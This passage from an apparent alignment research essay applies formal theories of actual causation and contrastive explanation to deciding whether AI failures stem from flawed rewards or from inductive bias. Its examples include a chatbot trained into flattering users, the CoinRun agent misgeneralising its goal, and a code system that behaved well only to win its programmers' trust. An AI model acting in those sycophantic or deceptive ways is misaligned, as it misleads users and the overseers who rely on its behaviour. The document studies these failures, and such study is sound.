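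The two versions differ less than this suggests. Halpern calls each member of such a pair "part of a cause", and remarks that what people call causes in everyday language are often such parts. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) points out that one can count each part as a cause too. But the 2015 definition distinguishes the model where both factors are needed from the model where either suffices, while the 2005 definition gives the same answer for both models.

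In a *pre-emption* model, the marks taught the chatbot to flatter early in training, and the bias then had nothing left to do. Two intermediate variables can represent this. Let $H_R = 1$ if the marks instil the habit and $H_B = 1$ if the bias instils it:

$$H_R = R, \qquad H_B = \min(B,\ 1 - H_R), \qquad O = \max(H_R, H_B)$$

When both faults are present, $H_R = 1$ and $H_B = 0$. If we hold $H_B$ at 0 and correct the marks, the flattery disappears, so the marks were a cause. The bias, like Billy, was not even part of a cause. If the bias had acted first, the roles would be reversed.

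| Model | Correct the marks only | Remove the bias only | Change both | Actual cause (2015 definition) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | No failure | No failure | No failure | Marks and bias, each by itself |
| Either suffices | Failure | Failure | No failure | The pair |
| Pre-emption | Failure | Failure | No failure | The marks |

If nothing is changed, the chatbot flatters the user in all three models, so neither seeing the failure nor learning that both faults were present helps anyone choose between them. Halpern's pollution example works the same way. Company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill the fish, each company is a but-for cause. If it takes 50, only the two together are a cause. If it takes 80, company A is the cause and company B is not. The dead fish and the dumping records are the same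 in each case, and the answer depends on the lethal amount, which biologists have to measure separately.

The table also shows that experiments that remove one cause at a time can separate the both-needed model from the other two. No combination of these removals can separate either-suffices from pre-emption, because those rows differ only in the last column. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2010) gives a general rule that a causal model of pre-emption must contain a variable whose value depends on which candidate was the actual cause. In its courtroom example, that variable is the side on which a bullet entered the victim. For the chatbot, copies saved during training might provide such a variable if they show whether the flattery appeared before or after the raters' marks came in, but outside observers rarely have these copies.

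Engineers find the same structures in other kinds of system. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a crash in a scene with several obstacles. The crash could be reproduced with only obstacles 3, 5 and 6, or with only obstacles 1, 5 and 6, so removing obstacle 3 alone didn't prevent it. The crash needed at least one of obstacles 1 and 3, much as the failure in the either-suffices model needs at least one of the marks and the bias.

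A list of the ways a system can fail is not enough to identify what caused a particular failure either. Reliability engineers draw fault trees, which show how component faults combine to bring down a system, and look for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations that do so. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) proves that under the 2015 definition, a fault must belong to some minimal cut set to be an actual cause, but belonging to one is generally not enough. Under the two older definitions, a fault that belongs to no minimal cut set can also be an actual cause, which is a fairly good reason to prefer the 2015 definition for this kind of work.

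### How much each factor contributed

In *Outer vs inner misalignment*, Ngo concedes that rewards and inductive biases both contribute to everything a policy does, which is why the proposal asks only what "primarily" caused a failure. An all-or-nothing definition of cause can't say which was primary. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a measure that comes in degrees. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, each voter is a cause of the victory in the older sense, but seems less responsible for it than a voter in a 6–5 election. They define the degree of responsibility as

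$$\frac{1}{N + 1}$$

where $N$ is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the candidate cause. At 6–5, any winning vote is already decisive, so each voter's degree is 1. At 11–0, five other people would have to switch first, so it is 1/6.

*Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (Alechina, Halpern and Logan, 2017) uses a version of degree of responsibility that suits the 2015 definition. The degree is $1/k$, where $k$ is the smallest possible total of the variables in the cause and the variables held fixed. In the both-needed model, the marks are a cause by themselves and nothing has to be held fixed, so $k = 1$ and their degree is 1, as is the bias's. In the either-suffices model, the cause contains two variables, so $k = 2$ and each has degree 1/2. In the pre-emption model, one variable has to be held fixed for the marks to be a cause, so their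 degree is 1/2. The bias has degree 0.

These degrees add up to 2 in the both-needed model, so they are not shares of a whole. In both that model and the either-suffices model, the marks and the bias have equal degrees, so even an investigator who knew everything about either situation would find no primary cause by this measure.

Ngo suggests instead measuring how much the training rewards would have had to change to prevent the misbehaviour. The failure is clearly an outer one if a few training examples had a large effect on the misbehaviour and would have been easy to correct, and clearly an inner one if the bias towards misbehaviour was so strong that changing the rewards would have been very unlikely to prevent it. Techniques that trace a model's outputs back to particular training examples might provide this measurement. Ngo expects rewards to be the main cause more often when the new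 situation resembles training, and biases more often when it is very different.

Like the degree of responsibility, this measure counts changes, but only changes to the marks. In the both-needed model, correcting the marks is enough to prevent the failure, so the measure attributes it to the reward. Yet removing the bias would also have been enough, so someone who measured how much the bias had to change could equally blame the bias. In the either-suffices model, correcting the marks doesn't prevent the failure, so the measure attributes it to the bias, although the marks were sufficient to cause it. Counting only changes to the marks has a practical justification, since developers can probably change their rewards more easily than their model's inductive bias and so want to know whether better rewards would have prevented the failure. But knowing that doesn't always identify the cause.

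The result of counting changes also depends on how finely one divides the reward into variables. Suppose the chatbot's training included 100 bad ratings, and flattery requires the bias and at least 60 of them. If "the ratings were flawed" is a single variable, it has degree 1, as does the bias. If each rating is a variable, 41 of them would have to change to prevent the failure, so each has degree 1/41, while the bias still has degree 1. The bias now looks far more responsible than any single rating, even though the training is the same.

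The deeper problem with "primarily" is that many failures have no single root cause. *Probability of Root Cause* (2026) finds no clear definition in the literature of what makes a cause a "root" cause. It also shows that tracing a chain of causes backwards is not enough to find the root, because a cause of a cause is not always a cause of the final outcome. The paper proposes its own definition and a way to calculate the probability that a given factor was the root cause. That may help when one factor caused another, but in the both-needed model neither the marks nor the bias caused the other.

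For policies that keep learning after deployment, Ngo asks how readily their goals would have changed in response to better feedback. If a little correction would have steered the policy away from the misbehaviour, the rewards during deployment were primarily responsible. Ngo doesn't specify whether "a little" means ten training updates or 100,000, because the concept is useful for describing a spectrum even without a boundary. It seems right to treat the original proposal the same way, since sorting failures into two categories discards most of the information about how much the rewards would have had to change.

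### Which other rewards count

That quantity also depends on which alternative rewards an investigator considers. The second clause of the definition requires only that *some* other value of the candidate cause would have prevented the outcome. If $R$ can be any reward scheme, some scheme would almost always have prevented a given failure, for instance by heavily penalising that behaviour. The reward would then be a cause of nearly every failure, including those people call pure failures of generalisation.

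Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, discuss a case with the same structure. Bob is in a room with a bomb that he could defuse by entering a secret 100-digit code. He runs away and the bomb explodes. Under the Halpern-Pearl definition, running away was a cause of the explosion, since entering the right code would have prevented it. Halpern and Pass offer a more general definition that doesn't need structural equations, in which an event is a cause if, given some other true fact, the outcome would not have happened without it. In one form of this definition, the answer depends on what Bob would have done in the closest situation in which he stayed. Running away was a cause if he knew the code, but not if he would have entered a wrong number. Halpern and Pass find this more reasonable for a 100-digit code, but think the Halpern-Pearl answer is arguably right for a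 single digit.

In training, this means asking which reward the designers would have used instead of the flawed one. (This is close to choosing a foil, the alternative one compares the failure with.) If raters had noticed that they were rewarding flattery, they would have marked it down, so the closest alternative to their marks prevents the failure. When nobody foresaw the situation in which a model fails, the closest alternative reward would probably have allowed the failure too. Some reward would have prevented it, but only in the sense that some code would have stopped the bomb.

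### Who chooses the variables

Halpern and Pearl accept that their definition identifies causes only relative to a given model, and that two closely related models can give opposite answers. They call this "a feature of our model, not a bug", because people can then argue about which model better represents the world, as lawyers already do. Halpern and Hitchcock say that the choice of variables is partly subjective. An engineer may blame a serious traffic accident on the design of the road, while a sociologist blames the pub where the driver got drunk. Both can be right, but they need different variables to express their explanations. Once someone has chosen the variables, the world determines which equations are correct, and in principle anyone can check them by intervening.

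A good choice of variables can avoid an argument about definitions. People disagree about whether the coin agent's training levels were part of its objective, but a causal model can include the levels as a variable without settling that. Suppose the agent learns whichever behaviour is rewarded, and if the reward fits both "reach the coin" and "run right", it learns the one its bias favours. The designers rewarded reaching the coin but always put it beside the wall, and the agent was biased towards running right. Either moving the coin around in training or giving the agent a different bias would have prevented the failure, so the levels and the bias were each a cause.

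The careless designer rewarded the agent for reaching the wall. Correcting only the reward rule would not have prevented the failure, because the coin was always beside the wall. Moving only the coin would not have prevented it either, because the agent would still have earned points for reaching the wall. Changing both would have prevented it, so the rule and the levels together were a cause. The flawed rule was therefore part of a cause, even though the agent received practically the same rewards as it would have under the correct rule. The bias by itself was also a cause.

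Analysts can also abuse the freedom to choose variables. Suppose an analyst takes the either-suffices model, where the pair is the cause, and adds a variable $N$ for "the bias acts without the marks", with $O = \max(R, N)$. In the actual case $N = 0$. If $N$ is held at 0 and the marks are corrected, the failure disappears, so the marks alone are now the cause. An analyst who wanted to blame the bias could instead add a variable for "the marks act without the bias". Halpern discusses the same move in the forest-fire example and considers the result a feature, because adding the variable shows that the modeller cares whether the fire came about in that particular way.

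One of Halpern and Hitchcock's rules for choosing variables limits this. Different variables should not stand for logically related events, because some interventions on them would then be meaningless. For example, nobody can make Martha say "hello" loudly without her saying "hello". If $N$ is only shorthand for "bias present, marks correct", then holding $N$ at 0 while correcting the marks and leaving the bias in place is a contradiction, and the argument against the marks fails. $N$ has to stand for a separate event that could have gone otherwise, such as the bias instilling the habit at some point in training. An analyst who uses $N$ in this way is proposing the pre-emption model and needs some evidence for it.

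They also suggest testing whether the answer stays stable as more variables are added. If it keeps reversing, one should distrust any particular model in the series, but if it settles down, that is a strong reason to accept the answer.

### What counts as normal

Equations and variables don't fully determine which causes people name. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, but the assassin has had a change of heart and never added the poison. The intended victim survives if there is no poison or if there is an antidote. The equations are the same for a forest fire that either lightning or a match can start. People readily call the lightning a cause of the fire, but most would not say the antidote saved anyone.

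Halpern and Hitchcock deal with this by ranking situations by how normal they are. An investigator asking what would have happened otherwise considers only alternatives at least as normal as the actual situation. A world in which the assassin poisons the coffee is less normal than the actual one, so it can't be used to show that the antidote was a cause. For similar reasons, people seldom blame a fire on the presence of oxygen.

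This can decide which factor counts as a cause in the both-needed model. Suppose correct marks are normal and nearly every network of this type leans towards agreement. Correcting the marks would make the situation more normal, so the marks count as a cause. Removing the bias would leave flawed marks and an unusual network, which is less normal than what actually happened, so the bias doesn't count. If instead every large set of marks contains some errors and the bias was peculiar to this one model, the same reasoning makes the bias the cause.

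What counts as normal may depend on statistics, morality, institutional policy, or how something is supposed to function. In an experiment that Halpern and Hitchcock cite, people read about a university department that let administrative assistants take pens from its office but not professors. They were more likely to name a professor's taking a pen as a cause than an assistant's in otherwise similar situations. An AI company's rules could have the same effect. If the company requires its teams to train on varied examples and one team ignores the rule, people will tend to blame the narrow data, however much the model's bias contributed.

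Halpern and Hitchcock admit that this may give a modeller too much freedom, since a suitable ranking can stop any candidate from counting as a cause. They reply that critics can appeal to research on causal judgement and to legal ideas such as the reasonable person standard, although these won't always single out one correct ranking. They also hold that judgements of actual causation can be partly subjective without causation being entirely subjective.

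In the chatbot example, two investigators who accept the both-needed model may disagree about whether the marks or the bias "caused" the flattery, because they have different ideas of what is normal. They will still agree about the result of every possible retraining, and therefore about every entry in the relevant row of the table except the last. Only the choice of which factor to single out is subjective. But people who ask about the origin of a failure are usually asking for that choice, so the answer is subjective even when all the facts are known.

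### Not knowing the cause, and knowing that there were two

An investigator may be unable to name one cause either because the true causal model is unknown or because it is known and contains two. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) repeats an example of the first situation. Ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, but only one has live bullets and none of them knows which one. That marksman has degree of responsibility 1 for the death and the others have 0, and examining the rifles would reveal who he is. The 11–0 election is an example of the second situation. Everyone knows how each person voted and how the votes were counted, but no single voter decided the result.

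Chockler and Halpern's "degree of blame" shows how easily a single number can hide the difference. It is the average degree of responsibility across the situations that someone considers possible, weighted by their probabilities. Each marksman's degree of blame is 1/10. Now suppose that an observer knows that the chatbot had flawed marks and a bias, and thinks the three models equally likely. For the bias, the degrees of responsibility are 1, 1/2 and 0, so the average is

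$$\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 0 = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

An observer who is certain of the either-suffices model also arrives at 1/2, and no evidence about this failure will change that figure, because it is already the correct answer. More evidence could move the uncertain observer's figure to 1 or to 0.

Uncertainty about the causal model is uncertainty about facts. Halpern builds a version of the forest fire example in which a background variable determines whether the fire needs both lightning and a match or only one of them, so not knowing the equation means not knowing the value of that variable. For the chatbot, the corresponding fact is how this network, with this training data, would have responded to different marks. A developer who can retrain the network can find out, but an outside observer can't, and usually can't even establish that the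 marks were flawed or that the bias existed. This lack of access is the more likely reason when an outsider reports the cause of a failure as "unclear", whereas a developer with full records who reports the same may be reluctant to name two causes.

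## How the answer depends on what the failure is compared with

People who ask why something happened usually want one cause. Even when there were several, they can often get one by saying what they expected to happen instead.

Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, uses the example of a famine in India. A local farmer may blame the drought, while an official at the World Health Organization blames the government for not storing enough food. Both name a real cause, but they answer different questions. The drought explains why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, and the lack of stored food explains why India had one when other countries with droughts did not. Philosophers call these explanations contrastive because they explain why one thing happened (the fact) rather than another (the foil).

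When people ask why something happened, they usually leave the foil, the alternative they are comparing it with, unstated. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a survey of how people explain things to each other, gives the example of asking why Elizabeth opened the door. The foil might be that she left it closed, that she opened the window, or that Michael opened the door instead. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but not if it is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that just as well.

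### The difference condition

Lipton's difference condition makes this exact. To explain why P happened rather than Q, one must name a cause of P that has no counterpart in the events leading up to Q's not happening. Suppose Smith developed paresis, a late effect of untreated syphilis, and Jones did not. If only Smith had syphilis, that explains why he became ill rather than Jones. If Jones had it too, Smith's syphilis is still a cause of his paresis, but it doesn't explain the contrast.

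The philosopher David Lewis had proposed a looser rule, under which an explanation need only cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q. Lewis explained a trip to Monash University rather than Oxford by an invitation from Monash. Lipton objects that if Oxford had also sent an invitation, the one from Monash would still satisfy Lewis's rule but would no longer explain the choice. Likewise, the flawed marks in training may well be a cause of the chatbot's flattery, but they can't explain why it flatters and a rival company's chatbot doesn't if the rival's marks were equally flawed.

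A foil also determines what to hold fixed. If India had not had a famine, perhaps there would have been no drought, or perhaps the government would have stored more food. Asking only why the famine happened leaves both possibilities open. Comparing India with other countries that had droughts holds the drought fixed. Such a comparison holds fixed everything the fact and foil share, including similarities the investigator doesn't know about. This is useful for studying a neural network, since nobody can list everything that two runs of the same network have in common.

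### A version in equations

Miller (2021), in *Contrastive explanation*, rebuilds the difference condition on Halpern's 2015 definition of actual cause. Miller distinguishes two kinds of question. A counterfactual question, "why P rather than Q?", concerns a single situation in which P happened and Q did not. Its answer is a pair of settings of the same variables, $\langle X = x,\ X = y \rangle$, that meets five conditions:

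1. $X = x$ is at least part of an actual cause of P.
2. Q did not happen.
3. In some hypothetical version of the situation, reached by intervening on the model, $X = y$ would be at least part of an actual cause of Q.
4. The two settings have nothing in common.
5. No larger set of variables meets the other conditions.

Miller's example is a simple program that identifies small creatures from their features. It labels an image "bee" if it finds six legs, five eyes, compound eyes, a stinger and four wings, and "fly" if it finds the same legs and eyes, no stinger and two wings. Suppose someone asks why it labelled an image "bee" rather than "fly". Having six legs is an actual cause of the label, since any other number would have changed it, but the fourth condition rules it out as an answer because a fly also has six legs. The remaining answers are the stinger (rather than none) and the four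 wings (rather than two). Someone who knew only the number of wings could give a correct answer without being able to list all the causes of the label.

A bi-factual question, "why P here but Q there?", compares two situations that both occurred. The answer gives a cause of P and a corresponding but different cause of Q. The situations may involve one model and two inputs, as when a program gives different diagnoses to two patients with similar symptoms. They may also involve two models and one input, such as a model before and after retraining on new data. Miller calls Q a "surrogate" in this case, but this section also calls it a "foil".

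### Four foils for the coin agent

The fact to explain is that the agent in CoinRun ran past a coin in the middle of a level and carried on to the end. Here are four things to compare it with:

| Foil | What stays the same | What makes the difference |
|---|---|---|
| The same agent gets the coin when it is beside the wall | The agent and its whole training | The shift in the coin's position |
| An agent trained with some coins moved gets the coin | Reward, training method, test level | The training levels |
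| An agent with a different inductive bias gets the coin | Reward, training levels, test level | The bias |
| Another agent gets stuck before the end | Reward, test level | The intact skill |

The agent runs to the right whether the coin is in its usual place or has been moved. The coin's position therefore explains why the agent got the coin in one level and missed it in the other, but not why it runs right.

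To explain that, one has to compare the agent with others that learned something else. Langosco and colleagues and Shah and colleagues (2022) both trained agents on levels where some of the coins had been moved, and found that these agents usually went for the coin. They differ from the original agent in the levels they trained on. When agents train in several stages, the order can matter as well. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object of one shape and colour in a maze, and then trained most of them again on a second object. They tested 108 such agents on 276 pairs of objects. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, and when the two objects shared a feature, swapping the stages could significantly change what the agent ended up preferring. Agents trained in opposite orders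 have earned the same kinds of reward in the same kinds of maze, so a list of their rewards and levels must include the order to show how their training differed.

Comparing the failure with an agent that has a different bias is more speculative. Langosco and colleagues expect a bias towards easily learned proxies to determine which goal an agent learns, and suggest a different bias as one possible remedy for their maze agent that preferred yellow things. But we can't infer from this which architecture, trained on the original CoinRun levels, would go for the coin. Biases are also hard to identify. The yellow-seeking agent followed colour over shape, whereas Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than colour. Both teams used the same training algorithm, but their mazes and objects differed, so the difference in results has several possible explanations.

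Compared with an agent that gets stuck, the coin agent failed in a way that required skill. Langosco and colleagues count dying or getting stuck as a failure of capability, and point out that agents without sufficiently diverse training tend to memorise sequences of moves that fail elsewhere. The coin agent had trained on levels with varied obstacles, so it could cope with new ones. Its training levels were varied enough to teach it to get through a level, but not to teach it the intended goal. Comparing it with an agent that gets stuck addresses the motive question, whereas comparing agents with different training or biases addresses the origin question.

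These answers don't conflict, as a small causal model shows. Let $C = 1$ if the coin is away from the wall in the test, $V = 1$ if its position varied in training, $B = 1$ if the agent's bias favours running right, and $K = 1$ if the agent has the skill to finish the level. Suppose, as a simplification, that

$$\text{outcome} = \begin{cases} \text{stuck} & \text{if } K = 0 \\ \text{runs past} & \text{if } K = 1,\ C = 1,\ V = 0,\ B = 1 \\ \text{gets the coin} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

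In the actual case, the agent runs past the coin, and changing any one of the four variables would have prevented that, so all four are actual causes. Under Miller's conditions, the shift, the training levels and the bias all qualify as answers to "why did it run past the coin rather than get it?", because changing any of them would have led the agent to the coin. Skill does not qualify, because an agent without it would not have got the coin either. Only skill qualifies as an answer to "why did it run past rather than get stuck?"

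So "rather than getting the coin" is still too vague to determine a single answer. The first three foils in the table each determine one because they also specify which agent got the coin and how it was trained.

### How much of the dispute this settles

A lot of the argument over objectives and generalisation seems to come from unstated comparisons. Someone who blames the coin agent's training is probably comparing it with the same network trained on better levels, while someone who blames its generalisation may be comparing it with a network that learned the right lesson from the same levels. Both can be right. The pull-request system that wrote useful code only to win the programmers' trust had inadequate feedback compared with a system whose trainers could see and penalise its reasons. It also generalised badly compared with a system that got identical feedback and came to care about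 useful code.

A forum post, *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment*, similarly argues that the confusion goes away once people define which responsibilities belong to the reward function and which to the training process. For example, people feel that a narrow AI system should learn not to kidnap anyone even without a specific rule or training data against kidnapping, so they assign that job to the training process. Such an expectation provides a foil, which is a system in which the training process did its job.

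But stating what a failure is compared with does not settle what to call the difference. Wentworth and Ngo could agree that training on varied levels would have produced a better coin agent and still disagree about whether the levels are part of the objective. Stating the comparison also does not reveal what reward a company would have given for merges by captives.

A larger difficulty arises when fact and foil differ in more than one way. Lipton observes that real cases seldom involve just one causal difference, and he leaves open what an explanation then requires. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on fixing the coin agent, describes a situation where a standard agent stayed stuck but an agent trained with a new algorithm, ACE, went back for the coin. The algorithm may not be the whole explanation, because the agents also differed in experience. The ACE agent had gone on learning in the test levels,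 although without any information about reward.

The same paper reports that the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more than the baseline agent's 55.50%. Without that baseline, the standard agent's result might look like partial success. Even the small gap between the agents may have nothing to do with pursuing the coin, since the standard agent had probably also learned to avoid monsters and lava and to keep from getting stuck.

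In the chatbot example, correcting the marks and removing the bias together prevents the flattery in all three causal models, so comparing the original chatbot with a foil that differs in both ways can't distinguish the models. Comparing it with a chatbot that had correct marks and the same bias would be more informative. But if either fault alone was enough to cause the flattery, that chatbot would flatter the user too, so there would be no contrast to explain.

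Changing only one factor may not even be possible in reinforcement learning, because an agent's actions affect what it sees next. An agent with a different bias will take different routes through the same levels and so learn from different experience. One can reasonably count this as an effect of the bias, but comparing two biases on exactly the same data requires recording the data in advance and training both agents on it.

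### Choosing a foil for a reason

Investigators can influence the answer by choosing what to compare the failure with. For example, a company that always compares its failing model with the same model on familiar inputs can always truthfully blame the unfamiliar input.

But choosing the comparison does not determine the answer. Once India is compared with other countries that have droughts, whether those countries had stored food is a matter of fact. In the same way, a developer who chooses to compare the coin agent with one trained on varied levels has no say in whether the second agent gets the coin. The result might embarrass the developer, or the two agents might behave the same way.

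There can also be good reasons to prefer one foil to another. Lipton imagines a car that belches thick black smoke. A full list of the smoke's causes wouldn't help the owner much, because many of them also cause the car to run normally, and removing one might just stop the engine. The owner needs to know why the car is smoking *rather than running normally*. Similarly, a developer could stop the coin agent from running past coins by training it so badly that it falls into the first pit. The useful foil is an agent that the developer could build and that gets through the level and collects the coin.

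A feasible repair therefore makes a sensible foil. If the developer can add levels with the coin elsewhere, it makes sense to ask whether an agent trained on them would have failed. If the developer can't get more varied data but can change the architecture, it is more useful to ask about the bias. The company that blames unfamiliar inputs has chosen a sensible foil only if it can keep those inputs from reaching its model.

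This criterion can leave more than one foil, because a developer may have several possible repairs. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) adds one that keeps the reward function but changes how training uses it. Standard training maximises the average reward across levels. The proposed training instead minimises the agent's worst expected regret, which is the gap between the reward it earns and the most it could have earned. A rare level where the coin and the wall are apart has little effect on the average, but an agent that ignores the coin there has high regret. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it approximately minimises worst-case regret. In grid-world experiments, regret-based methods were more robust than the standard one, although they didn't always find the ideal policy.

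If we compare the failure with what happens under this repair, we would have to say that the training objective made the difference, even though the reward was correct all along. The experiments don't completely isolate the objective, because the regret-based methods also choose which levels the agent practises on. If every available level has the coin beside the wall, an agent that just runs right has no regret on any level, so this repair wouldn't help without more varied levels.

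People who want to assign blame rather than make repairs may need a different comparison, such as with what a careful developer would have done given what was known at the time. Doing the same thing now might be impossible, or might cost far more than it would have then. An incident report can include both comparisons if its writers state which one supports each conclusion.

### Which comparisons an outsider can make

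An outsider who can run the coin agent on levels they design can compare its behaviour with the coin in different places. The agent's weights and training are the same in every run, so the outsider can establish, without knowing anything about them, that the coin's position determines whether the agent gets it. But to call a new position a *shift*, they need to know where the coin was in training, which they can't tell from the agent's behaviour alone.

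Outsiders can also compare recordings of the agent with recordings of a clumsier one that gets stuck. A recording of the first agent clearing pits and dodging enemies is good evidence that it had the skill to finish the level. But outsiders can't learn from the recordings which features of training gave one agent the skill that the other lacked.

Comparing agents with different training levels or different biases usually means training new ones. An outsider can do this for CoinRun because the game and the training code are public. For a commercial chatbot, the nearest substitute is a comparison with an earlier version or a competitor's product. But a new version may differ from the old one in data, feedback and training method together, and two companies' products will almost certainly differ in all three. The outsider can show that one chatbot flatters its users and the other doesn't, but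 not which of those differences caused it.

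## What behaviour leaves open about goals, competence and beliefs

Suppose an outsider studying a single model learned exactly what it would do in every situation, including situations that will never arise. The outsider still could not tell from this whether the model had a bad goal, because a model that pursues a bad goal well can behave the same way as one that pursues a good goal badly.

### Any goal fits any behaviour

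Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They were writing about inverse reinforcement learning, where researchers try to infer what people want from what they do, and human mistakes make that harder. The proof does not depend on the agent being human.

The proof uses three objects. A policy $\pi$ gives the agent's action in every state. A reward function $R$ gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1. Here it represents what the agent wants, which may differ from the reward its trainers used. A planner $p$ turns a reward function into a policy, with any errors and biases included, so $p(R)$ is what an agent with planner $p$ would do if it wanted $R$. A planner-reward pair $(p, R)$ fits the agent if $p(R) = \pi$.

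Take any policy $\pi$ and any reward function $R$, and let $p$ be the planner that returns $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. Then $p(R) = \pi$, so the pair $(p, R)$ fits the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann call this proof trivial. Even complete knowledge of a policy therefore rules out no goals. It also rules out few planners, since any planner that can produce $\pi$ does so for some reward function.

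A planner that ignores its goal looks like a cheat. But it is only one of three "degenerate" pairs that anyone can build from any policy:

1. The indifferent planner returns $\pi$ for every reward function, and we pair it with a reward of zero everywhere. This agent wants nothing and does what it does anyway.
2. The greedy planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward. We pair it with the reward function $R_\pi$, which gives 1 for the action that $\pi$ would take and 0 for any other. This agent wants to do exactly what it does, and never makes a mistake.
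3. The anti-greedy planner takes whichever action has the lowest immediate reward. We pair it with $-R_\pi$, which gives −1 for the action that $\pi$ would take and 0 for any other. This agent hates everything it does and gets every decision wrong.

The reversal in the anti-greedy pair also works for sensible pairs. For any planner $p$, define a planner $-p$ that treats each reward function as $p$ would treat its negative. If $(p, R)$ fits a policy, then $(-p, -R)$ also fits it, because the two minus signs cancel. For example, a chess player who wants to win and plays brilliantly makes the same moves as one who wants to lose but always picks moves that work against that goal.

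### Why simplicity does not remove the silly explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that Occam's razor can't rule out the hopeless loser, a theory most people would dismiss as needlessly complicated. Occam's razor is the rule, used by scientists, that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

They measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that can write it out, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. The simplest pair that fits the policy produces $\pi$ when its planner is applied to its reward function, so a program for $\pi$ need only be slightly longer than the program for that pair. A program that produces $\pi$ needs only a few more instructions to build a degenerate pair. For the indifferent planner, those instructions are roughly "ignore the input and return $\pi$". All three degenerate pairs are therefore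 almost as simple as the simplest pair. The reversed pair $(-p, -R)$ is also about as simple as $(p, R)$, since it only adds two minus signs, so simplicity can barely distinguish a goal from its opposite. In a talk on the result, Armstrong said that the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to be things like "humans are fully rational".

To show that Occam's razor would pick the wrong pair, they also need to show that the sensible pair is more complicated than the degenerate ones. They give arguments for this but no proof. A sensible account of a person has to specify how strongly each bias operates. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from participants' social security numbers changed how much participants would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of human errors has to contain thousands of such details, whereas the degenerate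 pairs contain no information about errors beyond the policy itself.

This is the weakest part of the case. A sensible pair can be very complicated and still be the shortest way to generate a very complicated policy. If it is, Occam's razor will favour it, but by only a few instructions, and a margin that small could depend on the programming language.

Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their theorem depends on the choice of programming language. It would be false in a language where the single character "0" stands for the sensible pair and every other pair needs an enormous program. They therefore restrict the theorem to "reasonable" languages, in which the few operations that build the degenerate pairs take little code, and note that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable in general. The exception doesn't help an investigator much, because designing a language that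 favours the sensible pair requires knowing which pair that is.

Other measures of simplicity do no better. Counting running time as well as length might penalise the greedy planner, which has to run $\pi$ once for every action it considers, but the indifferent planner runs about as fast as $\pi$ itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complicated excludes all three degenerate pairs, but still allows hybrids that use the indifferent planner in some states and the greedy one in others.

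### The ambiguities that more tests can remove

Some ambiguities about goals are easier to resolve than this one. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the agent always acts optimally and ask what then remains unknown about its reward function.

Some of what remains is only a matter of units. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, just as it makes no difference whether someone counts money in dollars or cents. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability and consider it superficial. (They put one other case under this heading: an agent that is indifferent between all states may do anything at all, so no test can exclude indifference.)

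Experimental unidentifiability, as they call it, matters more because it concerns real differences in what the agent wants. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to a square $x$. It may value only $x$, or it may also value another square, $y$, a little less and pass through $y$ whenever that doesn't lengthen the trip. Its behaviour in this maze fits both explanations. In a second maze, with the walls in different places, the agent's route shows that it also values $y$. In a third, it goes to $y$ when $x$ is at least 11 steps away and $y$ is at most 4 steps away, which gives some idea of how much it values $y$.

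An experimenter who can choose any environment can recover the agent's whole reward function, up to units, in few tests. The experimenter first offers the agent choices between pairs of states, many pairs at a time, and keeps the winners until one favourite remains. The same process in reverse finds the state the agent likes least. The experimenter then compares every other state with gambles between the best and the worst. If the agent is indifferent between a state and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best outcome, that state is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of $d/\varepsilon$, where $d$ is the number of states and $\varepsilon$ is the accepted error. For 1,000 states and an error of 0.01, about 27 environments are enough.

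Real experimenters have less freedom, and Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only add walls to a ten-by-ten grid. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. With a single maze, even the best method they tried was far off, and its largest error on any square averaged more than 5.

The argument here depends almost entirely on the assumption of optimality, which fixes the planner and so makes every choice direct evidence about the goal. Armstrong and Mindermann drop this assumption. New environments are then no longer decisive, because each surprising choice could reveal a preference or be another mistake.

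### Wanting to go right, or missing the coin

The coin agent may have run past coins because its goal is to go right and it is good at doing so. Alternatively, its goal may be to get coins, but it detects them only when they are beside the wall, so it keeps heading for the place where coins have always been. With suitable details, both explanations predict exactly the same policy.

| What the agent wants | How it turns that into behaviour | What went wrong |
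|---|---|---|
| To go right | Competently | It has the wrong goal |
| To get coins | Competently, except that it overlooks misplaced ones | It made a mistake |
| Nothing | It makes the same moves whatever it wants | Neither |
| To make exactly the moves it makes | Perfectly | It has a very odd goal |
| To avoid exactly the moves it makes | As badly as possible | Everything |

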